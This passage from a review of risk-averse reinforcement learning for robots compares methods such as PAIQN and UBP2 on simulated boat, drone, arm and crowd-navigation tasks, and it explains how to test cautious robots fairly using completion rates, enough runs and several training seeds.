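PAIQN with its own rule for choosing actions had the highest success rate at every level of difficulty. In hard layouts it succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 82.7% for the same critic with a risk-neutral rule. This difference, 130 layouts against 124, could easily be chance. The new training made a larger difference. With the risk-neutral rule, the success rate in hard layouts rose from 73.3% with the standard critic to 82.7% with PAIQN's.

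That gain could also be due to luck in training. The paper reports the spread across three sets of 50 layouts, but no results from several separately trained networks. On the same task, the standard networks that Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained varied widely in success rate. Applying PAIQN's run-time rule to the standard critic would have shown whether the rule helps without the new training.

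In a simulated indoor drone task with 300 layouts, PAIQN had a success rate of 84.3%, compared with 70.2% for the standard method at its best. PAIQN did not reduce collisions, with a rate of 7.0% compared with 6.2% for the standard method. Its higher success rate came from having fewer runs that neither reached the goal nor collided, about 9% compared with 24%. The standard drone had trained at a random CVaR level in each episode, so the more cautious episodes may have taught it to hover.

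The same critic achieved 84.0% when it was risk-neutral, so the run-time rule contributed almost nothing to the drone's improvement. Zhang, Chang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.0001 for the drone, which subtracts only about 1.4% of a standard deviation from the mean. The method still needs tuning for each task. They chose ρ on separate validation layouts and then kept it fixed, and the boat's value was 50 times the drone's. All the tests were in simulation.

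### Uncertainty that does not measure danger

A penalty on epistemic uncertainty can make a robot avoid useful actions as well as harmful ones. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robot arms using comparisons between pairs of movements instead of a hand-written reward. It trains ensembles to predict the reward, the next state and the long-term value. While it gathers comparisons, a planner adds a bonus for uncertainty in all three, which sends the arm towards situations it can learn from.

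Reversing the sign of the bonus at test time made the planner avoid uncertainty, and success fell on all four reported tasks.

| Task | Normal test | Uncertainty penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Press a coffee machine's button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Open a tap | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Open a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Three of the penalised results have standard errors of 20 to 24 points, so the size of each drop is uncertain. The penalty applied to the planner, but the normal test used the learned policy, so a planner with no bonus or penalty would have been a better comparison. Nabail and colleagues speculate that their uncertainty estimate is useful for exploration but not a reliable measure of risk.

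This is to be expected, because an exploration bonus should be high wherever the robot has something to learn, including where it doesn't know how good the outcome will be. Suppose one network predicts a return of 2 for a new corridor and another predicts 8, while staying put is certain to return 0. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. With a penalty of twice the standard deviation, the corridor scores −1 and the robot stays put, although both networks predict that going would be better. Kahn and colleagues' drone avoided this problem because its ensemble predicted collisions, so disagreement meant uncertainty about harm. The UBP2 estimate also includes some ordinary randomness, because disagreement about the next state and the value mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

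### How to test a cautious robot

A collision rate is misleading without a completion rate. When Li and colleagues tested five methods in a simulated crowd crossing the robot's path, an older planner that treats people as repelling forces had the fewest collisions, in 16.8% of runs. But it reached the goal in only 1.8% and ran out of time in the other 81.4%. Their own risk-averse robot collided in 21.4% and reached the goal in 77.7%. It had fewer collisions, fewer timeouts and shorter trips than Yao and colleagues' robot, so more caution need not mean less progress. However, in a familiar crowd it spent 4.3% of its time intruding on people's space, compared with 3.1% for Yao and colleagues' robot, a difference that a collision rate does not measure.

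Many studies also average time and energy over successful runs only, which favours a robot that gives up or crashes on difficult trips. In the easy boat layouts, the PAIQN critic at α = 0.25 had the lowest energy use in the whole comparison but reached the goal in only 13 of 150 runs. A fair report would give the share of all runs that ended in arrival, collision, timeout or leaving the area, along with the time spent standing still. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal come close to this by counting a run as a safe success only if the robot arrives without touching anyone, and by reporting collisions and freezing separately.

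Tests of a method meant to improve the worst outcomes should measure those outcomes, which takes many runs. At the doorway, where the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is −14, an estimate from 100 trips has a standard error of about 8, which falls to 0.8 with 10,000 trips. A robot with no collisions in 300 runs could still have a true collision rate of 1%, and reliably telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs of each policy. More runs of the same network do not remove luck in training, so researchers also need to train each method several times. They also need to tune the simpler alternatives, such as a fixed α, as carefully as their own method.

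A sampler like the one Greenberg and colleagues used in training can reduce the number of test runs needed in a simulator. In a toy problem where the worst tenth of outcomes averaged 0.05, their sampler reached about that average in only two rounds. This works only for hazards in the simulator.
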